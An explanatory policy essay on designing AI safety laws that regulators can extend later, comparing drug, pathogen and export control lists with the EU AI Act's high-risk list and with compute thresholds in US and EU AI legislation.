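# Extensible legal frameworks for AI safety: building rules now that can be extended later

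## What an extensible legal framework is and what AI law covers today

An extensible legal framework is a law that establishes a regulator, a procedure and a set of limits, and lets the covered items or duties change later without a new act of the legislature. Drug control and export control have worked this way for decades, with an agency keeping the list of substances or goods that the law covers. Legislators in Brussels, Washington and several US states are now writing rules for artificial intelligence and must decide how far to copy this design.

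A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. An agency is a public body that carries out statutes, and a regulation is a binding rule that an agency makes under power given by a statute. An agency can change its regulations without a vote in the legislature, as long as it stays within the statute. Many AI laws rely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to build a model from data. Most of these laws use it to determine which systems count as frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Compute is only a rough indicator of capability, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the finished model can do.

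### The pacing problem

Technology often changes faster than statutes, regulations and courts can adapt. Scholars of emerging technology call this the pacing problem. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, argues that AI makes the problem worse because even a model's developers may not know at first what it can do.

The first draft of the European Union's AI Act, from 2021, followed the methods of product-safety law and sorted AI systems by what people use them for. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, legislators made major last-minute revisions to cover generative models, which have no single use to sort them by (Hadfield, 2026, *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*). The Act came into force in August 2024. According to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025), the compute used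 to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year on average between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, compute grows 64- to 125-fold during three years of lawmaking.

AI bills have stalled in the US Congress. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. State legislatures seem to move faster. According to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the number from the year before, and enacted almost 150.

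Even a statute that passes quickly can soon go out of date. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to get ahead of home taping. The personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost at once. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the resulting choice an evidence dilemma. Governments may entrench policies that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

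Waiting may also do more harm than it seems to. Kolt and colleagues point out that where harm spreads through connected systems, a measure that would have worked early may no longer work once the facts are clear. They compare this to a pandemic, in which border closures help most when officials know least. The comparison holds only for AI risks that spread this way. A legislature has time to study a harm that builds slowly and visibly, and nobody yet knows which kind will dominate.

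### The four parts of a regulatory law

Any regulatory law has to specify whom it covers, what they must do, who may change either of those, and how the state enforces the rules.

A hypothetical one-sentence statute might require any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report serious safety incidents to the state technology office within 72 hours or pay a fine of up to $1 million. The statute specifies who is covered, what they must do and the penalty, but not who may change these terms, so only the legislature can. If developers learned two years later to build equally capable models with a fifth of the compute, and those models fell below the threshold, nobody would have to report incidents involving them. Covering them would require a new bill, with committees, floor votes and a governor's signature.

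A second sentence could let the office change the figure by regulation, after public consultation, to any value between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷. The office could then lower the figure as the technology changes without going back to the legislature. The reporting duty, the fine and the permitted range would stay the same, and the range's lower limit would keep the office from regulating every hobbyist with a graphics card.

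Drafters can make a law's duties and enforcement extensible in the same way. The law can require companies to report "such other information as the office may specify," and it can let the office suspend sales of a model under stated conditions.

The EU AI Act is partly open in this sense. Kolt and colleagues write that amending the Act itself will be difficult, but that the European Commission can change certain key provisions through delegated and implementing acts, which are rules it makes under powers in the Act. Technical standards and a code of practice for general-purpose AI supply further detail. They also note that it is unclear what information the EU would need to add an AI application to the Act's high-risk list or remove one. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, since rules that try to anticipate every contingency also have limits. However, a company will find it harder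 to contest a change the less the statute specifies the grounds for making it.

### Three grades of emptiness

An extensible law may already contain many rules or almost none. An empty framework, sometimes called scaffolding, is an extensible framework that a legislature enacts while its lists, duties or powers still have little content or use. Empty frameworks fall into three grades, which differ in what a company would notice the day after enactment.

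**Capacity only.** The government gains staff, information and testing ability, and companies at most have to report information to it. Hadfield and two co-authors proposed a registry of this kind in July 2023. Developers would confidentially disclose a model's size, the nature and sources of its training data, the tests they had run, and the capabilities and risks they knew of. They would not have to meet any standard. The proposed threshold was just above GPT-4, then the largest model available. It marked the limit of the government's knowledge, not the point where danger begins. Winter and Bullock likewise want governments to build capacity and flexible authority before they write substantive rules.

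A statute can create an **unfilled duty**, which obliges companies to comply with requirements that an agency has yet to write. The SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House of Representatives released as a discussion draft around the start of December 2026, is largely of this type. It would require models to meet government safety standards that do not exist yet. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, could make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and then keep to them. It could also demand a specified level of human oversight. In their reading, that would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

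**Dormant powers** to restrict or halt AI are complete on paper but unused. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill would also create an active duty, requiring developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down, whether or not an order ever came.

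One statute can contain all three grades, and they need not take effect in order of severity. The SAFE AI draft would let the Commerce Secretary use its strongest power, emergency halting orders, almost immediately, before the standards exist. Most other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Labels can mislead too. In Hadfield's registry, commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so suspending a registration would rapidly stop the model's deployment. She presents this off-switch as an advantage of registration. A reader worried about abuse would call the registry a dormant power, and that accurately describes how it works.

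### What an extensible framework is not

A vague standard can also cover new technology. Colorado's AI Act, passed in May 2024, told companies building high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" that their algorithms do not discriminate against consumers, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. When a statute gives only a phrase like that, courts decide what it means one dispute at a time, usually after the harm, and a company finds out what it should have done when it loses. In an extensible framework, the regulator instead announces a new duty before enforcing it.

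Voluntary commitments are even easier to change because they bind nobody. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework a living document and plans to review it regularly. Executive orders fall between voluntary commitments and statutes. President Biden's order of October 2023 placed binding reporting requirements on some developers, but it rested on presidential authority, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A president can't revoke a statute, but can neglect to use the powers it grants.

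A precautionary ban, such as a law prohibiting AI research until developers prove it safe, imposes its full restrictions from the first day. An extensible framework might eventually include a restriction just as strict, but only if someone decided to impose it, following the procedure and staying within the limits that the legislature had set.

### AI law in December 2026

The EU AI Act is the broadest binding law. It applies across sectors and set up new regulatory institutions. In the United States, the binding rules for frontier models come from the states and are mainly transparency duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in effect since January 2026. It lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies can check the companies' claims. Ziosi and her co-authors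 describe the law as a way of generating evidence for later policy. That puts it close to the capacity-only grade, although its disclosure duties are already binding.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large frontier developers must register with a state office by that date (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and fines run to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch, 2026, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*). The state is still hiring and organizing the staff to run it. Its AI oversight office got its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov.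 Hochul announces*), and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit only on 17 November. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July and which takes effect in 2027. It requires annual audits of developers' safety practices by independent third parties (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*), a duty the other two states' laws are not known for.

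Congress has passed no frontier AI statute. It is considering three serious bills, the SAFE AI draft, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would displace stronger state laws. MONITOR goes furthest on licensing, since developers would need approval before releasing a model. SAFE AI is the only one with a Republican backer, and its sponsors are the most explicit about extensibility. Representative Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "built to adapt as the technology changes" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

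The White House works through voluntary commitments. Its AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, but a company that missed the deadline would break no statute. Informal pressure can still be heavy. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR's licensing regime would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releases.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Any pending bill lapses when the present Congress ends, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft that its sponsors have not yet introduced.

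## Control lists that can be amended without a new law

A legislature can keep a law's coverage open by putting the covered items in a control list, a separate schedule that an agency may amend. The statute's duties and penalties apply to every item on the list, including any the agency adds later. In the United States, for example, anyone who handles a "controlled substance" must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), unless they are the final user. The statute also sets criteria for listing, names the official who may add or remove items, and prescribes a procedure. In the United States this is usually notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a proposal, then takes and answers public comments before making the rule final.

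The US lists for drugs, pathogens and exports have very different records.

### Drug schedules

The Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, holds substances with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, and people may handle them lawfully only in federally approved research. Congress can add a substance by passing a law, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can add one by formal rulemaking, which gives opponents a right to a hearing. Before the DEA starts, the Department of Health and Human Services evaluates the science, and if it recommends against control, the DEA may not list the drug.

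Underground chemists can alter a molecule slightly and sell the result long before that procedure ends. Congress therefore gave the DEA a faster route, temporary scheduling, in 21 U.S.C. 811(h). If the agency finds an imminent hazard to public safety, it can put a substance in Schedule I by order. It must first consider the history, current pattern, scope and significance of abuse, and the risk to public health, according to Drug Policy Facts. It then publishes a notice, informs HHS and waits at least 30 days. The order lapses after two years, although the DEA can add up to one more year while permanent rulemaking is under way, according to the regulation reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 1308.49*. Congress lengthened these periods in 2012, from one year and six months respectively. No court can review a temporary order, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 21*, so the time limit is one of the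 main checks on the power.

The Act also covers some unlisted drugs as "analogues" of listed ones, if their chemistry or effects are similar and the seller intends them for human consumption. The DEA considers this weaker than listing.

Until 2018 the DEA and Congress generally listed illicit relatives of fentanyl, a Schedule II painkiller, by name, one or a few at a time. On 6 February 2018 the DEA used a temporary order to list a whole class, defined by the changes a chemist might make to the fentanyl molecule. The class contains thousands of chemicals, and scientists don't know what many of them do. This lack of evidence appears to have kept the DEA from listing the class permanently, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). When the order's two years ran out, Congress extended it to May 2021, and then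 several more times, before making the listing permanent in July 2025 with the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025). Without Congress, the DEA could have kept the order in force for only three years.

### The select agent list

A 2002 bioterrorism law requires HHS to keep a list of germs and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health. Laboratories that possess, use or transfer these "select agents" must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which manages the list for HHS. HHS chooses agents based on their effect on human health, how contagious they are, whether treatments and vaccines exist, and anything else the Secretary considers appropriate. It must review and republish the list at least every two years.

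The reviews take longer than that. The Agriculture Department, which keeps a companion list, opened a review with an advance notice in July 2010, proposed changes in October 2011 and finished in October 2012 (APHIS, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002*, 2012). The CDC published its own changes the same month, dropping 23 items and adding three viruses, according to CIDRAP News' *Changes in select agent rules concern public health labs* (2012). The additions included the SARS coronavirus, which had caused a deadly international outbreak in 2003.

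Taking something off the list can be slower still, even when almost everyone agrees. In March 2020 the CDC asked for comments on possible changes, and 325 of the 335 replies supported removing one or more species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and rarely spread between people. Two opposed removal. An advisory committee finished reviewing the comments that December, but the proposal didn't appear until January 2024 and the removal took effect in January 2025. According to the CDC's final rule in the Federal Register (2024), commenters said the listing had impaired work on diagnostics and vaccine delivery, and they linked it to fewer people entering the field.

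The CDC can also list an agent in a day. In November 2021 it added viruses made by inserting genes for "virulence factors" from the 2003 SARS virus into SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19. It used an interim final rule, which took effect on publication, and collected comments afterwards. The CDC explained in *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2021) that nobody oversaw these experiments and that it could not predict how infectious or virulent the resulting viruses would be. Laboratories had 30 days to report any such viruses and three months to register, and they needed approval before making new ones.

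This entry describes a way of making a virus, so it covers viruses that don't exist yet. Laboratories were unsure what it meant, and two of the three commenters asked the CDC to define its terms. The agency added a definition of "virulence factor" to its final rule in the Federal Register (2023), more than fifteen months after the duties began. The third commenter objected that the listing would slow science. By September 2022 no laboratory had applied to work with the viruses, perhaps because nobody wanted to make them or perhaps because the listing put people off. The CDC estimated that registering would cost a mid-sized laboratory about $79,000 if it was new to the program and about $67 if it had already registered for other agents.

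### Export controls and the list that Congress ordered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps the Commerce Control List of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Each entry has a code and, usually, technical parameters. Exporters need a license to send a listed item to certain countries. Many entries come from four multilateral regimes, which are groups of supplier countries that agree on common controls.

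Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in August 2018, ordered the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to control their export. It told officials to consider how far other countries had developed a technology, how controls would affect American research, and whether controls would slow the technology's spread. Congress set the criteria and the process but did not list any technologies itself.

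Three months later BIS published 45 sample technologies in 14 categories, including artificial intelligence and biotechnology, and received 246 responses. The expert committee advising BIS first met under its new mandate in May 2020. In June 2020 BIS listed 24 items connected with chemical weapons, pathogens and toxins. Rafaelof (2021), in *Unfinished Business*, a report for a congressional commission on relations with China, found no direct link between those items and the categories BIS had proposed. Nearly three years after the Act, BIS still had no finished list.

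The acting head of BIS disputed that picture before the same commission three months later. In *Prepared Statement of Jeremy Pelter*, Pelter (2021) said there would never be a separate list, because new items go onto the existing one. By his count, BIS had added 37 emerging technologies through four rules between May 2019 and October 2020, and 36 of them also went through the multilateral regimes. The exception was presumably software that uses neural networks to analyze geospatial imagery, which BIS placed in a temporary category in January 2020. BIS had been adding items agreed in those regimes since long before 2018, so Pelter's count doesn't show how many of the 37 additions resulted even partly from section 1758.

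The missing entries also weakened a second law. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens foreign purchases of American companies, uses the export lists to decide which deals investors must report. Rafaelof wrote that without finished lists, it was unclear how many transactions the committee should have reviewed. Foreign investors took part in just over $17 billion of funding for American AI startups in 2019 and 2020, and some of those deals might have required a filing.

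Pelter attributed the delay to the technology itself, since officials have trouble writing an entry that exporters can apply consistently when researchers don't know which line of work will succeed. The statute made this harder because it didn't define "emerging" or "foundational." In May 2022, BIS stopped sorting technologies into the two groups, saying this would speed up its controls (Export Compliance Daily, 2022). An interim rule that August listed four technologies that a multilateral regime had agreed on the previous December, including design software for advanced chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Established on Four Emerging and Foundational Technologies*.

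Brain-computer interfaces, one of the categories the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had named in 2018, were still at the comment stage in October 2021. Coonen (2023) complained to a House committee that nearly every emerging technology on the list he examined, apart from some in semiconductors and biology, had no export controls. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 says only that the bureau worked to identify critical technologies and that this "will lead to" new controls. BIS had planned a new section 1758 rule for December 2025. The rule reached the White House for review in June 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026).

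Limited regulatory capacity must be part of the explanation. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), the BIS division that writes export rules and processes licenses had 217 posts in 2013 and 218 in 2024, although in the meantime Congress had given it section 1758 to carry out and the war in Ukraine had led to many new controls. Each new list entry also brings license applications, and BIS processed about 30,500 of them in 2025.

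BIS has had much less difficulty with its Entity List, which names foreign companies and institutions that American exporters may not supply without a license. BIS added 142 names in 2025. An official who wants to list a company has to show what the company has done, but doesn't have to predict where a field of research is heading.

### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time between an item's first appearance and the day the law's duties apply to it. It is the time an agency takes to notice the item plus the time it takes to list it. There is rarely a public record of when an agency noticed an item, but the listing process is on record at least from the first published step, and the recorded listing times vary widely.

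| Item | First public step | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug under a temporary order | Notice of intent | In force 30 days later at the earliest | At least 1 month |
| Chimeric SARS viruses | None before the rule itself | Listed November 2021 | Immediate on publication |
| Four chip and engine technologies | Multilateral agreement, December 2021 | Listed August 2022 | 8 months |
| Select agent review of 2010–12 | July 2010 | Rule published October 2012 | 26 months |
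| Removal of three *Brucella* species | March 2020 | Delisted January 2025 | 58 months |
| Brain-computer interfaces | November 2018 | Not listed by October 2021 | Over 35 months |

How much a long window matters depends on whether anyone can sell a substitute. Nobody redesigns the SARS virus to get around a regulation, so when the CDC finally listed it, the entry stayed good. Drug sellers do redesign their products. Suppose that after a listing they need *R* months to bring out a substitute, and that the agency then needs *W* months, the full exposure window, to notice and list that one. The cycle repeats every *W* + *R* months, and an unlisted substitute is on sale for *W* of them. The share of time during which buyers can get an unlisted product is therefore

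*W* / (*W* + *R*).

If the noticing time is three months, *W* is 4 months with the 30-day minimum for a temporary order and 29 months with a listing time of 26 months, like that of the 2010–12 select agent review. If chemists need two years to develop a substitute, an unlisted product is on sale 14% of the time under the faster agency and 55% under the slower one. If they need only two months, the figures are 67% and 94%, so the market is open two-thirds of the time even under the faster agency, whose window is more than six-sevenths shorter. If the next compound is already developed, *R* is zero and the share is 100% however fast the agency works.

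The problem is worse with many independent sellers. If together they introduce one new compound a month, the average number of unlisted compounds in circulation equals *W*, which is about 4 in the fast case and 29 in the slow one.

The same thing has happened with computer chips. In October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips above certain performance limits. Within about a month Nvidia, the leading maker of such chips, was offering Chinese customers the A800, whose slower links to other chips kept it under the limits. BIS did not tighten the rule to cover the A800 until October 2023, so for roughly eleven months Chinese buyers could get a close substitute without a license. The 2022 rule still had some effect, because the A800 was worse for training large models.

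### What listing a whole class costs

An agency can escape this race by listing a class of substances rather than individual compounds. A new compound that fits the definition of fentanyl-related substances is illegal from the day a chemist first makes it. The 2025 Act lets the Attorney General publish a list of substances that fit the definition, but a compound that fits is illegal even if it isn't on the list.

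The drawback is that the law also covers substances nobody has shown to be harmful. The Congressional Research Service reports that some critics say the fentanyl definition includes inactive substances and misses dangerous opioids with an unrelated structure. Mandatory minimum sentences apply to certain offenses involving members of the class. Several bills would have created a quick way to remove compounds that turn out to carry little risk, but the 2025 Act does not, so a harmless compound has to go through the DEA's usual procedure. The *Brucella* case shows how long a delisting can take when nobody treats it as urgent. Congress did make research registration easier. Scientists already registered to study Schedule I or II drugs can begin qualifying new projects within 30 days of notifying the DEA.

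Overly broad controls can also drive away an industry's customers. In 1999 the United States began treating commercial satellites as munitions, while other countries kept licensing them as ordinary dual-use goods. American firms' share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05, according to figures Pelter cited. Other factors may have contributed to the drop, but firms in a later survey estimated that they lost roughly $1 billion to $2 billion in sales between 2009 and 2012.

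BIS introduced its own class rule in September 2025, extending the Entity List's restrictions to certain affiliates of listed companies. This closed a gap that had let listed companies buy through subsidiaries. Less than two months later, BIS suspended the rule until November 2026 because of trade negotiations with China (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026).

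### The EU's list of high-risk AI uses

The closest thing to a control list in AI law is Annex III of the EU AI Act. It lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and groups them in eight areas that include education, employment, policing and border control. Developers of listed systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight, among other duties.

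Article 7 lets the European Commission add or change entries by delegated act if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is at least as great as that of the uses already on the list. The article lists eleven factors for the Commission to weigh, including how autonomously the system acts, whether it has already caused harm, whether people can opt out of its decisions, how reversible the result is, and how large the benefits are. The Commission can delete an entry if the use no longer poses a significant risk and deletion would not lower the overall level of protection.

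Article 7 lists factors but sets no threshold for evidence, the gap Kolt and colleagues pointed out. The comparison with existing entries is only as clear as those entries. The first condition, that a system belong to one of the eight areas, is a firmer limit. For example, a companion chatbot doesn't obviously belong to any of them, and adding a ninth area would take an ordinary amendment to the Act.

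The Act requires the Commission to review the list once a year. After the Commission adopts a change, the European Parliament and the Council of member states normally have three months to object, and can take three more. Including drafting and consultation, even a quick amendment would probably leave a newly identified high-risk use off the list for well over half a year. The Commission adopted no amendment to Annex III in 2024 or 2025, and probably has adopted none since. It had little reason to hurry, because the Act as passed didn't apply the high-risk duties until August 2026, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. The power to amend the list is therefore almost untested, and the lack of amendments so far is only weak evidence of how the Commission would use it.

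### What an AI list could name

A list of **uses** holds up well when people switch models, since an employer who changes models is still ranking job applicants. The AI Act also applies the developer's duties to anyone who puts a general-purpose system to a listed use. Regulators can identify most listed uses by asking an employer or a bank how it makes decisions. But this works only for uses carried on openly. Someone who asks a general-purpose model for help with a weapon won't register that purpose, and a model that behaves dangerously during testing has no declared use yet.

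A list of **named models** would be precise but would go out of date almost at once. A regulator can identify an exact copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, by computing a digital fingerprint of the file, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Anyone with the weights can retrain a model slightly in hours or days, so *R* is close to zero, and companies replace their own models every few months. An entry would therefore have to cover a model "and its derivatives", which is a class listing and raises the question of how much change makes a new model.

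**Capabilities** come closest to the risk itself. A list entry such as "able to give substantial help in making a pathogen" would cover every model that could do it, including future ones. Similarly, a 2019 bill would have listed opioids by the receptor they act on, whatever their structure. But models are harder to identify this way than drugs. Pharmacologists can measure whether a compound activates a receptor, while evaluators have no equally settled test for what a model can do, and a model may fail a test only because the testers prompted it badly. New abilities can also seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Kolt and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o3, which solved over 25% of the problems on a hard mathematics test where earlier models had managed 2%. Noticing time could therefore be long for an entry like this even if listing time were zero.

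**Hardware** is what export officials have managed to list, because a chip is a physical object with a manufacturer and published specifications. The Bureau of Industry and Security has changed these controls repeatedly without a new statute, both tightening and loosening them. In 2025 it restricted exports to China of Nvidia's H20 chip, which companies had previously been able to export there without a license. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy for certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Hardware is only an input, though, so a chip entry applies equally to a laboratory designing medicines and one training a dangerous model, and a regulator cannot tell from the list which use a buyer intends.

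BIS has tried once to control exports of AI models themselves. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added controls on the most advanced American models alongside the chips used to train them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, but that same week BIS announced that it would not enforce it and planned to rescind it. The rule had identified the controlled models by the amount of computing used to train them, rather than by name or capability.

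## Thresholds and triggers that switch duties on

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced a list of items with a number when it defined the AI models it wanted to control by the computing used to train them. Most AI laws also use a number, called a coverage threshold, and apply their duties to whoever is above it. American law already has many such thresholds. Businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping under the Fair Labor Standards Act, and banks with $250 billion or more in assets get closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. The $250 billion figure is a proxy for a risk that regulators can't measure directly, so it doesn't mark the exact size at which a bank becomes dangerous.

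*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, explains that an AI threshold can measure the developer (its headcount, for example), the cost of building a model, the model's performance, or its impact, such as the number of users. Developers can estimate compute before training, but test results and user numbers come only afterward, so a duty that has to apply earlier can't depend on either.

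### How compute fails as a proxy

For several years, developers improved their models mainly by pretraining them (training them to predict text) with ever more data and chips. Performance rose with scale along fairly predictable curves called scaling laws. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that regulators could therefore forecast roughly what a training run would produce, and that they knew which few companies could afford a large one. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that at the end of 2024 about 20 models appeared to exceed the European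 threshold and no known model exceeded the American one.

Developers then found other ways to improve models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which works through a problem before answering and does better the longer it runs. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and it almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training (Ball and Ramakrishnan, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, 2025). Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer that uses 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount of computing on each answer can get by with about a hundredth of the training compute. Yet no threshold regime surveyed in *Beyond Training* (2026) attaches any duty to the computing a model uses when it answers.

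A developer can also start from an existing model. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one and gains much of its ability with a fraction of the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for distillation cutting the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. For fine-tuning, or further training on specialized data, they would count the compute once it exceeds 15% of that used to train the original model, because performance improves measurably at about that point.

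Even an honest developer may not know what counts toward its computing total. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computing used to generate artificial training data, runs that crashed and restarted, or failed tests of new techniques. States could answer differently, so the same model might be above the threshold in one state and below it in another. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), governments with compute rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent way to verify them. Bommasani and colleagues warn that an earlier New York AI rule let companies decide whether it applied to them, and most did nothing.

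Large training runs need large, visible clusters of chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that thresholds depend on this staying true, and that developers may learn to spread a single run over many small sites.

### The hundred-million-dollar test

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have added a second proxy, training cost, to make up for the weaknesses of compute alone. It would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, "as reasonably assessed by the developer." From 2027, a state agency would have reset the compute threshold every year, but it could not have changed the cost threshold, which would have risen only with inflation.

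Critics had said that as computing got cheaper, a pure compute threshold would cover far more than frontier models. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the dollar test in response, to reassure startups, but that it would have been more or less obsolete within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that matched the best of its day. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model.

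Critics of this comparison object that $6 million is a small part of what R1 cost. That figure leaves out earlier research, failed experiments, salaries, chip purchases and the later training that turned the base model into R1. These omissions are a good reason not to conclude that anyone with $6 million could have built R1. But the objection is a much weaker defense of SB 1047, because the bill also counted only the market price of the computing used to train a model, not the company's wider budget.

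A better objection is that R1's base model would probably have fallen short on compute as well. If $100 million buys 10²⁶ operations, as the bill's pairing of the two figures suggests, $6 million buys about 6 × 10²⁴. The dollar test would therefore have mattered mainly from 2027, when the agency could have cut the compute figure to 10²⁴ to reach models like R1. Those models would still have been exempt because they cost too little to train, and only a new act could have changed that.

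### Who may move the line, and which way

| Law or bill | Threshold | Who can change it | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ operations | European Commission | Up or down |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ operations | State agency, yearly from 2027 | Up or down |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | $100 million training cost | Nobody; it follows inflation | In practice, up |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | Legislature, after yearly recommendations | Up or down, by new act |
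| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 10²⁶ operations; revenue and spending tiers | Commerce Department | Up only |

The EU's figure creates only a presumption. The Commission can change the figure by delegated act, though it had not done so by April 2026. It can also designate a model below the threshold after weighing factors such as benchmark results, the size of the training data and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that the threshold misses. A model like R1 could come under the Act this way without any change to the threshold. Caputo doubts that regulators will use this route much, because a small office needs a cutoff to decide where to look.

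From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise legislators every year on whether to update SB 53's definitions, but the definitions change only if legislators pass a bill. SB 53's revenue floor protects small firms, as the dollar test in SB 1047 was meant to. A 2025 California Assembly committee analysis describes a $100 million floor, added to avoid overburdening startups, and the final law raised it to $500 million.

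Section 3(f) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text of July 2026, lets an Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for changing them or leaving them alone. A change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule. This delay is odd, because a waiting period normally gives companies time to prepare for new duties, whereas raising the thresholds can only relieve them of duties, so the delay keeps small firms under the law for about six more months.

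### What an upward-only line lets through

Suppose training efficiency triples every year, so that each year a developer needs a third as many operations to reach the same capability. After *t* years, a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations needs

10²⁶ / 3ᵗ.

That is 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. About a month later it drops below the EU's threshold as well.

Tripling each year is close to the best-known estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, a factor of 2.8 a year. The plausible range was five to 14 months. At those rates, performance that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take between 3.6 × 10²⁴ and 3.0 × 10²⁵ in two years. The estimate uses data up to 2023 and covers pretraining, so the current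 rate may well be faster if reasoning methods are included.

Under section 3(f), a new company that trains a model with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in the second year doesn't have to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor or report incidents, even though the model can do everything that led Congress to draw the line at 10²⁶. A large company that already has these duties gets a smaller exemption. Its framework must cover each of its frontier models, but an efficient new model below the line doesn't count as one. If the Under Secretary has raised the line to 10²⁷ to spare smaller firms, the exemption covers models that would have needed up to 9 × 10²⁷ operations at the start, 90 times the original line.

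A power to lower the threshold would help only a little on this timetable. The two years between reviews and the 180-day delay add up to two and a half years, during which efficiency would rise nearly 16-fold. Writing the rule would take additional time.

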